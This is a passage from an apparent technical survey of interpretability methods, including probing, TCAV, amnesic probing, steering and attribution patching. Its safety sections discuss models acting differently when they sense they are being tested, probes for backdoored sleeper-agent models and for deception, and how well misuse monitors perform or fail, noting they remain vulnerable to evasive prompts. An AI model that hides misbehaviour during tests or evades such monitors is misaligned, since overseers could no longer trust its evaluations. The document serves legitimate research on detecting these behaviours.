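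Alain and Bengio trained linear probes on ResNet-50 to predict the ImageNet class of a picture. The error on held-out pictures was 99% at the input, 94% after the first block of layers, 77% after the eighth and 31% after the sixteenth. A later layer cannot contain more information about the picture than an earlier one, but the error can still fall because a linear probe measures how easy the information is to extract. They illustrated this with a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as hexadecimal digits. Both contain the same information, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only in the photograph. A high probe error therefore doesn't prove that a layer lacks the information.

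A low probe error doesn't prove that the network learned anything, either. In an untrained network for handwritten digits, passing the image through random layers reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%. The architecture can process images in useful ways even without training, which is much the same reason that untrained networks can produce convincing saliency maps.

Language researchers were using probes at about the same time. Barez and colleagues list studies from 2015 onwards that tested whether a layer's activations encode syntactic categories, semantic roles or the length of a sentence. By 2019 researchers had catalogued many properties that probes could find.

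### Matching single units to concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, examined individual units and trained no classifier. They assembled images with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to lamps and cats, mostly marked pixel by pixel. Their program finds the activation level that a unit k exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the images. In each image x it marks the region M_k(x) where the unit exceeds that level, and compares it with the region L_c(x) that carries the label c:

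IoU = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|,

where both sums run over the images. If a unit marks 100 pixels, the lamps cover 150 and the two regions share 50, the score is 50/200 = 0.25. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector if it scored above 0.04 for some concept. That is a low bar, but they report that other thresholds ranked the networks in the same order.

Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units are more meaningful than random directions in a layer's activation space. They multiplied the 256 activations of one layer by a random rotation matrix. A network that undoes the rotation in its next step gives the same outputs, yet the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. Single units are therefore more meaningful than random directions, but the experiment doesn't show that they are the best directions to study, and Bau and colleagues acknowledged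 that a concept often corresponds to several units together. The result also shows that two networks with identical behaviour can differ greatly in how easy their internals are to interpret.

### TCAV: a probe joined to a gradient

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which combines a probe with a saliency gradient. A user can apply it to test, for example, whether a classifier's "zebra" score depends on stripes.

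1. The user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. For some concepts, 30 pictures were enough.
2. A program records the activations h that both sets produce at one layer and trains a linear classifier to separate them. The unit vector v at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing to the striped side, is the concept activation vector.
3. For each zebra photograph, the program computes the derivative of the zebra score along v, which is D(x) = (∂S_c/∂h) · v.
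4. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which D(x) is positive.

For a layer with two units, let v = (0.6, 0.8) and four photographs have gradients (1, 0), (2, −1), (−1, 0.5) and (0, 1). The derivatives along v are 0.6, 0.4, −0.2 and 0.8. Three of the four are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75.

A gradient saliency map shows the derivative of a class score with respect to each pixel. As Kim and colleagues explain, TCAV instead takes the derivative along a direction in activation space that a probe has found. For example, the probe alone would show that a layer encodes stripes, and the derivative also shows whether the zebra score responds to them.

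Any set of pictures yields a vector, but the vector may be meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and discarded a concept unless its scores differed significantly from 0.5. This removed a false result in which dots seemed to matter for recognizing zebras.

Researchers tested TCAV on networks trained on pictures with captions, some of them wrong. Removing the captions at test time showed how much each network relied on the picture, and the TCAV scores closely matched this. Fifty people looked at saliency maps for the same networks and judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more. They were right only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

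One weakness of TCAV is that its derivative, like other gradients, can be zero in a saturated network. Another is that its concept vector may include whatever else the example pictures have in common. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, pinstripes came first. The user also has to think of a concept before testing for it, as in the experiment with hospital tags.

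### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe may score well because the activations represent a property, or because the probe has learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to estimate how much of the accuracy comes from the probe's own learning. Their main task was to predict which of 45 parts of speech each word belongs to. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so "ran" might be tagged as a preposition wherever it occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising the tag for each word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

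For the first layer of ELMo, a language model that preceded BERT, they found

- linear probe: 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0,
- MLP probe: 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5.

The two probes have similar accuracy but differ in selectivity. The MLP could memorise almost any assignment of tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

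This resembles the shuffled-label test for saliency maps, except that Hewitt and Liang scrambled the probe's labels and left the model unchanged. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that its own probe reached 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although another test in the paper suggested otherwise. The paper questions whether random tags isolate what the probe itself has learned. Activations encode which word they belong to, and a layer that makes this easier to read will also make the tags easier to memorise.

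### Removing the information

Even a selective probe doesn't show that the model uses the property the probe detects. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by deleting it from the model's activations and measuring how much performance fell. Their co-authors included Jacovi and Goldberg, who in the same year distinguished faithful explanations from plausible ones.

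If a linear probe finds a property along the direction w, one can remove that direction from an activation vector h:

h′ = h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w.

Now w · h′ = 0, so the probe can no longer detect the property. A new probe may detect it along another direction, so the program repeats the step until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Elazar and colleagues then passed the altered vectors to the part of BERT that predicts words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

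| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word prediction before | Word prediction after | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.12 | 36 | 94.00 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.34 | 264 | 94.12 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.50 | 585 | 94.12 | 12.31 | 56.47 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.00 | 738 | 94.12 | 7.05 | 12.31 |

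The probe found phrase starts easily, but deleting that information did no harm, so BERT did not need it at this stage. Earlier layers may still have used the information. Coarse parts of speech clearly mattered. The evidence for grammatical relations is weaker than the fall in accuracy from 94.12 to 7.05 suggests, because removing 738 random directions from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors did nearly as much damage.

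Elazar and colleagues also reported that probe accuracy did not correlate with a property's importance. Their test covered only six properties, so it had little chance of detecting a correlation, but the phrase-start result alone refutes the assumption that a model uses every property a probe can find. Amnesic probing meets both criteria that Barez and colleagues set for mechanistic work.

### Steering

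Researchers can also add a direction instead of removing it. To steer a model, they replace an activation h with

h′ = h + αv,

let the model continue from there, and compare its output with the original. The number α sets the strength. Representation engineering is the general name for reading and changing high-level properties in this way. Steering doubles as a test of a probe, because a direction that merely accompanies the behaviour may have no effect. A large α, however, can push activations to values that never occur in normal use, much as SHAP's filled-in values create impossible patients.

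Safety researchers have applied both operations to a model's awareness that it is being tested. Asking the model directly is a poor method because the question itself mentions testing. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that linear probes can extract this awareness from the activations. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which documents its safety tests, has a section on inhibiting such representations and auditing the steered model. In *Anthropic Published Yudkowsky’s Case*, the pseudonymous blogger savvyoverthinking summarises the result as an increase in misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with misuse. If this second-hand summary is accurate, ordinary tests may make a model look safer than it is. However, disturbing activations can also damage a model in general ways, so the result needs to be compared with the effect of disturbing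 random directions, as in amnesic probing.

### Probes for deception

Studies of deception probes mostly report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

In an early test, Anthropic built probes for the models that Hubinger and colleagues had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. The probes were trained on generic examples, such as a question about whether the assistant was doing something dangerous, answered "yes" in one version and "no" in the other. These examples contained no information about the trigger or the bad behaviour, yet the probes predicted when the models would misbehave with an AUROC above 0.99. This is partial progress towards finding a fault whose details nobody knows. But the researchers had planted this fault, and trained-in triggers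 may leave unusually clear traces. As with heatmaps, the probe would also have nothing to detect if the test set didn't include the trigger.

Later studies found that deception probes often do worse on unfamiliar data. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), three of five probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 on data like their training data, but the best reached only 0.722 on two unfamiliar datasets combined. The probes had been trained on pairs with different instructions and identical answers. The best score was 0.992 on the unfamiliar dataset built the same way, but 0.706 on role-playing conversations, where the deception was in the answer itself. A probe by the research organisation Apollo had scored 0.964 on the role-playing dataset with a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, so model size may explain part of the lower score.

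Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, concluded that deception is several different things. Their best universal probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The larger figure is an upper bound because they chose the probes after seeing the results. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, was more optimistic. Probes that scored above 0.96 on clean tests failed when the style of the text changed, but training on varied styles raised their scores to about 0.98, even on styles not included in the training. This fix works for a kind of variation the developer has anticipated, but a new kind of deception may differ in ways other than style.

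### Probes for misuse

A monitor on live traffic has to work at one threshold, and attacks are rare. Suppose one request in 100,000 is an attack, and a probe catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. In a million requests, it catches nine of the ten attacks and raises about 10,000 false alarms. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) warns more generally that a high score on stored data does not validate an alarm, and cites a monitor with an AUROC of 0.94 that could make an agent less successful when allowed to intervene.

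Probes are attractive mainly because they need little extra computation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) points out that checking every request with a second language model takes a lot of computation, whereas a probe reuses activations that the first model has already computed. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes at Anthropic to recognise requests for information about biological weapons. The better probes performed as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the model they guarded. A probe that averaged over all tokens did worse, because a long harmless text dilutes a short harmful passage. To avoid this, the team scored each token, kept a running average m_t = ½s_t + ½m_{t−1} of the scores s_t, and used its highest value. If 20 consecutive tokens out of 100,000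 score 1 and the rest score 0, the plain average is 0.0002, but the running average rises almost to 1.

Anthropic then built probes into a production system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). A linear probe screens every exchange, and a second probe and a separate classifier together judge those it flags. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with a refusal rate of 0.38% for its predecessor. It used one-fortieth as much computation as a single large classifier and one-eighth as much as a two-stage system without probes, which is the more relevant comparison for probes. According to Anthropic, the added computation fell from 23.7% to about 1%. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no tester found a single strategy that drew detailed answers to all eight forbidden test questions.

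Google DeepMind published fuller error rates. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and compared them with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to do the same job:

| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary coding requests | False alarms, harmless security questions | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, very long prompts | Overall weighted error |
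|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 1.05% | 11.41% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.07% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 3.53% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.71% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.09% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 2.04% |

The weighted error covers further test sets and counts a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The selected probe computes averages within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest. It was trained only on short prompts but still worked on very long ones, where older designs had failed almost completely. According to one caption in the paper, the probes outperform language models, but Flash has the lower error in the table. The probe, however, costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Sending the 8% of cases in which the probe's result was inconclusive to Flash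 gave a lower error than using either alone, though the error bars are wide. All the classifiers remained vulnerable to prompts written to evade them. Google has since deployed such probes in Gemini.

The selected probe contains an MLP and ten attention heads, so it is much more complex than the probes Hewitt and Liang recommended. This doesn't matter for monitoring, because an accurate alarm is useful regardless of whether the model or the probe did most of the computation, or whether the model uses the information. These probes are therefore useful for safety without explaining anything about the model's computation. They need labelled examples of the behaviour they detect, so they can't replace an audit that looks for unknown faults.

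### Where probing came from

Very little of this work descends from saliency maps. Alain and Bengio began by asking how information passes through a network's layers. They discussed heatmaps as related work and observed that a person has to judge by eye whether the highlighted region makes sense. The language studies came from computational linguistics, where researchers wanted to know how much grammar a network had learned.

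Network Dissection and TCAV have closer ties to explainable AI. DARPA's explainable-AI programme helped fund *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), the longer account of that method. Kim and colleagues developed TCAV as an alternative to saliency maps, citing early evidence that random networks could produce maps similar to those from trained networks. Justin Gilmer, who worked on TCAV, also co-wrote *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. But Kim and colleagues took the idea of meaningful linear directions from research on representations, including work by Alain and Bengio and by Bau and colleagues.

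*Constitutional Classifiers++* and the Gemini paper, which describe the new monitors, both cite Alain and Bengio for linear probes. Some of the same people also contributed to both the earlier and the newer research. Bengio co-wrote the 2009 report that introduced activation maximization, and he and Elazar are co-authors of the 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues. Neel Nanda co-wrote *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* before working on the Gemini probes.

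Probing is thus good evidence that academic research gave AI safety a working tool, but much weaker evidence that research on post-hoc explanation did. TCAV would not exist without saliency maps, but the probes now used to monitor Claude and Gemini could have developed in much the same way without them.

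## Saliency formulas inside present-day circuit analysis

Circuit analysis, unlike probing, uses a saliency formula almost unchanged. To find which parts of a language model matter for a task, researchers multiply a gradient by the difference between two activations. This is gradient times input, applied inside the network. The product is a fast estimate of the effect that activation patching, a slower experiment, would measure, so researchers can check the formula by running the experiment.

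### Activation patching and causal mediation analysis

Causal mediation analysis is a statistical method for measuring how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Suppose a drug gives some patients a headache, they take aspirin for it, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug's indirect effect is the part that passes through the aspirin. Its direct effect is the effect it would have if aspirin use stayed the same.

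*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to language models. The treatment was a change to one word of the prompt, and the mediator was a neuron or attention head. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. To measure how much of this change passes through one neuron, the researchers left "nurse" in the prompt, set the neuron to the value it takes for "man", let the model finish and recalculated the ratio. This replacement is called activation patching. To measure the direct effect, which does not pass through the neuron, they changed "nurse" to "man" and held the neuron at its value for "nurse".

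On sentences with ambiguous pronouns, patching just 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads had as much effect as patching all of them. A GPT-2 with random weights showed no similar pattern, so the result passed the kind of check that guided backpropagation had failed. Vig had picked out one of the strongest heads a year earlier by looking at attention maps, and patching supplied causal evidence for that guess.

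*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2024) cites this work for activation patching and reports little consensus on how to set it up. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation as other names for the technique.

A common test case is indirect object identification (IOI). In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda gives a model a clean prompt, an unfinished sentence in which John and Mary go to a store, ending with "John gave the bag to". The right continuation is "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, the second "John" becomes "Mary", so the right continuation is "John". The output measure is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A researcher can copy a clean activation into the corrupted run to see whether it is enough to restore the answer "Mary",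 or copy a corrupted activation into the clean run to see whether that answer depends on the activation it replaces.

The two directions of patching can give different results, as Nanda shows with AND and OR. In his example, both inputs are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Copying one clean input into the corrupted run raises the output of OR from 0 to 1 but leaves AND at 0. Copying one corrupted input into the clean run lowers AND from 1 to 0 but leaves OR at 1. Patching in both directions can therefore distinguish two functions to which SHAP gives identical scores. Patching in only one direction would make the inputs of one function look irrelevant.

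The drawback of patching is the amount of computation it takes. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) notes that the number of forward passes needed to patch k components on n examples is proportional to n times k. Testing the connections between components takes even more passes, since even GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections. For single neurons, *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron positions in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

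### One gradient in place of many patches

Attribution patching replaces these runs with a first-order estimate. Let m(a) be the output measure as a function of one activation a, with the rest of the input held fixed. If patching changes a to a′, the first term of a Taylor series gives

m(a′) − m(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a,

with the gradient taken at a. One forward pass on each prompt supplies a and a′ for every component, and one backward pass supplies all the gradients. Nanda estimated the saving for GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads. Patching every head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. The estimate takes about as much computation as four, since a backward pass costs roughly twice a forward pass, so it is 30,000 times faster.

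Gradient times input with a baseline x̄ scores an input feature as

(x_i − x̄_i) · ∂S_c/∂x_i.

In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) call a version of attribution patching "essentially identical" to this formula. This version uses an internal activation instead of a pixel, and that activation's value in the other run instead of the black image.

Using a paired prompt as the baseline partly solves an old problem. A black image represents absence only by convention, and a classifier's training data may not have included one. A paired prompt is an ordinary sentence, and a′ is a value the model actually produces. Patching a′ into the other run may still create an unusual combination of activations, as with SHAP's filled-in patients.

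The pair of prompts also limits what patching can find. In the IOI example both prompts call for a name, so the components that recognise this behave alike in both runs and patching misses them. Nanda considers this useful because it isolates one part of the computation, but he warns that the result applies to a narrow set of texts. He mentions a head, in a small model that writes Python documentation, that copies repeated patterns in one part of the task and tracks the previous token in another. A narrower set of prompts could have made it seem to have a single function. Safety work faces a further difficulty, because someone must choose a behaviour and write two prompts that differ in it, which is hard to do for a fault that nobody suspects.

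### A flat gradient and its repair

The estimate fails where the gradient at the starting point does not represent the whole change. Take

m(a) = max(0, a − 1)

and let patching move a from 0 to 3. At a = 0 the function is flat, so its gradient is 0 and the estimate is (3 − 0) × 0 = 0. The true change is m(3) − m(0) = 2. A researcher would discard a component that matters.

Integrating the gradient along the path corrects this. The gradient is 0 for the first third of the way and 1 for the remaining two thirds, so its average is 2/3, and 3 × 2/3 = 2, the true change. Saliency maps have the same saturation problem and the same remedy, integrated gradients. Attribution patching can also exaggerate an effect as well as miss it. From 3 to 0, the gradient at the start is 1, so the estimate is −3, while the true change is −2.

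Transformers have flat regions of this kind. When an attention weight is close to 0 or 1, a small change in a query or key barely changes it, but a patch may change it a lot. Nanda compared estimated and true effects on IOI in GPT-2 small. The estimates were accurate for the outputs of heads and most layers, but inaccurate for the first MLP and the whole residual stream.

He attributes the second failure largely to layer normalisation, which rescales a vector v to a fixed length. Lengthening v slightly does not change the rescaled vector, so the gradient in that direction is zero. A patch to one head is usually a small step in some other direction, but a patch to the entire residual stream can have a large component along v, which adds nothing to the gradient-based estimate.

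The output measure can also cause a zero gradient. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, point out that attribution patching cannot use the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the patched and unpatched outputs. Before any patch, that divergence is at its minimum of zero, so every gradient is zero too.

### From edges to circuits

Syed and colleagues extended the estimate from components to the connections between them, called edges. Because each component reads a sum of earlier outputs, the score of the edge from u to v is

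(z′_u − z_u) · ∂L/∂(input of v),

where z_u and z′_u are u's outputs in the clean and corrupted runs and L is the output measure. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores every edge with two forward passes and one backward pass, then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores as the circuit.

Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC, an automated method that prunes edges by repeated activation patching, on three tasks with known circuits. EAP recovered the known circuit better on two of them, and a version of ACDC did better on the third. But EAP's scores were poor estimates of the true effects. On the Python documentation task, R² was only 0.27, and the fitted line suggested that EAP overestimated effects by about a factor of two. A method can evidently rank edges well enough to find a known circuit while getting the sizes of their effects wrong. The benchmark is also weak because,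 as they concede, the circuits people found by hand are imperfect.

Hanna and colleagues therefore tested circuits for faithfulness instead. In circuit research this word has an operational meaning. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt but gives every edge outside the circuit its corrupted activation. If b is the full model's performance on clean prompts, b′ its performance on corrupted ones and c the performance with only the circuit intact, the score is

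(c − b′) / (b − b′).

A score of 1 means the circuit reproduces the model's performance on this task. The circuit may still be incomplete, since it could lack components that work against the right answer.

Their method, EAP-IG, runs the model on blends of the two prompts' word vectors and averages the gradients. Five blends were enough in practice, although averaging so few gives only an approximation. In the example above, five evenly spaced points ending at a = 3 give 2.4 instead of the exact value, 2.

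On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as EAP circuits. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained about 1,000 edges, partly because many of the selected heads had no incoming edge. On naming a thing's category, such as "gems" for diamonds, a version of EAP-IG reached full faithfulness at 2,000 edges, while EAP reached only half that. On a task about later and earlier years, the gap in faithfulness was about 0.1. But on IOI, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from actual activation patching soon passed 0.8.

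Integrating the gradient improved the scores' correlation with the true effects but did not consistently bring their values closer. The choice of path may be one reason. EAP-IG blends whole prompts, so all components change together. For the smooth versions of AND and OR, x₁x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, this gives x₁ a score of ½ in both cases. But corrupting x₁ alone in the clean run lowers AND by 1 and leaves OR unchanged. The plain gradient at (1, 1) matches both effects. Integrating the gradient to fix saturation can therefore bring back the ambiguity between AND and OR that integrated gradients has on inputs. Changing one component at a time avoids this but needs a separate path for each component.

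Hanna and colleagues also found that shared components are poor evidence of a shared mechanism. The circuits for naming categories and for naming a capital's country had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit scored 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit scored 0.2 on the category task.

### Missed components

For researchers searching a large model, a false negative is worse than a false positive. They can rule out false positives by actually patching the highest-scoring components, but they will never check a component that scores near zero. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind identified two sources of false negatives and built a corrected method, AtP\*.

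The first source of error is saturated attention. The fix is to calculate the new attention weights exactly after a query or key changes, and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

The second problem is cancellation, which can occur when a component affects the output both directly and through later layers, with opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, for a total of 0.1. If the linear estimate of the indirect effect is −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. AtP\* runs one extra backward pass per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute scores. Blocking a layer that carries the indirect effect removes the cancellation.

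Kramár and colleagues found that plain attribution patching located important components with less compute than any alternative they tried, and that AtP\* did better still. They also proposed patching random groups of the unchecked components to put a statistical bound on the size of any effect the search missed. Saliency maps came with no such estimate. The bound covers only the behaviour and prompts the researcher chose.

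Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) avoids the problem of flat gradients in a different way. For a unit g with a single input z, it uses the ratio g(z)/z instead of the slope g′(z) that a gradient method uses. If g(z) = min(z, 1) and z = 3, the slope is 0 but the ratio is 1/3, and 3 × 1/3 gives the correct contribution of 1. In 2024, AttnLRP extended LRP's rules to the attention layers of transformers. Relevance patching (RelP), which Jafari, Eberle, Khakzar and Nanda introduced in 2025, replaces the gradients in attribution patching with LRP's coefficients. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, credit RelP with more faithful circuits.

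### Attribution between learned features

Heads and neurons often have several functions, so later methods score the features of sparse autoencoders instead. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues estimated the effects of these features with a form of integrated gradients that interpolates between a component's outputs on the two prompts, whereas EAP-IG interpolates between the prompts themselves. Hanna and colleagues report that the Marks method performs about as well as EAP-IG but takes longer, because its running time grows with the model's depth. Methods that score features involve many more units than earlier circuits did, reaching tens of thousands of components according to *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), by Zhang, Zheng and Wang.

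Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic changed the network so that the attribution would be exact. Their 2025 paper *Circuit Tracing* replaces a model's MLPs with transcoders, which are trained to reproduce an MLP's output through a sparse set of features. For each prompt it also holds the attention weights and normalisation factors at the values the original model produced. What remains between two features is linear. Apart from constants and error terms, feature t receives the input

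z_t = Σ_s w_st a_s,

so the contribution of an earlier feature s is its activation times a weight, w_st a_s. An attribution graph draws the active features as nodes and these contributions as edges, and keeps the strongest.

The product w_st a_s is again gradient times input, since w_st is the derivative of z_t with respect to a_s. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had made the same argument for adjacent layers in 2018, and Nanda had suggested freezing attention patterns because heads then become linear. Fixing the attention weights helps make the calculation exact, but it also means the graph can't explain why a head attended where it did, which the query-key circuit determines. The graph also describes a substitute for the model, so Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the original model and checked whether its output changed as the graph predicted.

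### Second-order corrections in 2026

Zhang and Wang returned to the Taylor series and added its next term. If δ = a′ − a and H is the matrix of second derivatives of m, the corrected estimate is

δ · ∂m/∂a + ½ δᵀHδ.

A program can compute this with one more backward pass, without writing out H. For large changes, it divides δ into several steps and corrects each one. On max(0, a − 1), moving from 0 to 3 changes the output by 2. A single step still gives 0, because the function has no curvature at 0, but five steps give 1.8.

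Their table compares the methods by their percentage error on the five most important components, relative to the range of the true effects. These are some of the results:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Correction, one step | Correction, five steps | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
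| Gemma-2-2B, recalling facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling facts | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | not run |

The reported error reduction of up to 82% comes from IOI in Llama. On factual recall in the same model, the error fell by about 8%, to nearly half the range. One step greatly increased the error in Pythia-410M, where the change in activations was too large for the approximation.

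Integrated gradients remains hard to beat. With equal compute, the multi-step correction did better on two of nine tasks and matched it on the other seven. Zhang and Wang describe integrated gradients as infeasible for the larger models because it would take about 25 days of GPU time per task. But by their count, ten-step integrated gradients and their five-step correction both take ten backward passes per head, so it is unclear why they could run only the correction on Llama.

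Their more useful contribution may be a warning score, which divides the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. In GPT-2, one head ranked 7th by true effect on IOI but 27th by attribution patching. The score flagged this head, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

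*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* actually patches a few components, learns how the estimates for them err, and uses this to correct the estimates for the rest, within one prompt or across several. The paper also cautions that accurate estimates for single components do not guarantee that a circuit is faithful when researchers intervene on all of it together.

### What the circuit papers cite

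Judging by its citations, circuit analysis borrowed less from saliency research than the similarity of the formulas suggests. Vig and colleagues took activation patching from causal inference. They cited saliency methods mainly as a contrast, because these usually ignore a model's internal structure, although they noted that one could in principle compute saliency for internal representations. Kramár and colleagues credit the first-order estimate to Nanda and to two papers from 2016 and 2017, by Figurnov, Molchanov and their colleagues, on reducing the computation networks need. Syed and colleagues cite no saliency papers. A first-order Taylor expansion is ordinary calculus, so researchers could have arrived at the estimate without saliency research.

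Nanda knew the attribution literature. His post lists integrated gradients and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* as related work, but he had found no earlier use of gradients to approximate patching. He began the project at Anthropic and gives much of the credit to his team there, including Olah, who had co-written *Building Blocks*.

The repairs draw explicitly on saliency research. Hanna and colleagues write that research on input attribution had already analysed and improved a method very like EAP, and they took integrated gradients from that research. RelP also borrows from LRP, and one of its co-authors, Ashkan Khakzar, had worked with Davies on the history of both fields. Zhang and Wang used Integrated Hessians, a method for measuring interactions between input features, for comparison. Its first author, Joseph Janizek, also worked on SHAP and on the COVID-19 X-ray models. The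 vocabulary carried over too. The 2025 paper that introduced EAP-GP, another variant, has "saturation effect" in its title.

Much of this work is also academic. Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion co-wrote the 2020 mediation paper, the EAP-IG paper and *Sparse Feature Circuits*. Hanna and colleagues worked at universities in Amsterdam and Haifa, with support from an OpenAI fellowship and an alignment grant from Open Philanthropy. Circuit researchers took a formula from research on explaining predictions, where its failure and the remedy were already known, so they did not have to solve the same problem again.

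## Whether mechanistic interpretability repeated the earlier failures

Circuit researchers inherited a saliency formula and its known faults, but explainable AI's larger problem was that researchers accepted explanations because they looked right. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into breaking a network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. Several mechanistic descriptions looked sound until someone tested them with a random model, another dataset or a different intervention.

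### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the idea of the 2018 randomization tests to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), citing those tests as precedent. They trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They then replaced each model's weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and trained new SAEs on the randomized model's activations. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector for every token, even when the same word recurred.

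They scored the SAEs by automatic interpretability. A language model reads texts that activate an SAE feature and writes a description of it. The model is then given texts with some tokens marked, and judges from the description whether the marks show where the feature was active. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower, which agrees with a 2023 finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

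A random network can score well because it preserves structure that was already in the text. Suppose an activation is x = Dz, where z lists the strengths of a few active features and the columns of D are their directions. A layer with random weights W turns it into

Wx = (WD)z.

The directions change, but the same few features are active. An SAE can therefore find a clean feature for "cat" in an untrained model, because the word is rare and always enters the model as the same vector. Edges survive in the saliency maps of untrained image networks for a similar reason. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers with non-linear units make activations sparser, but did not determine which effect matters more.

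The SAEs from trained and random models did differ in a way that the usual score missed. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ_t p_t log₂ p_t,

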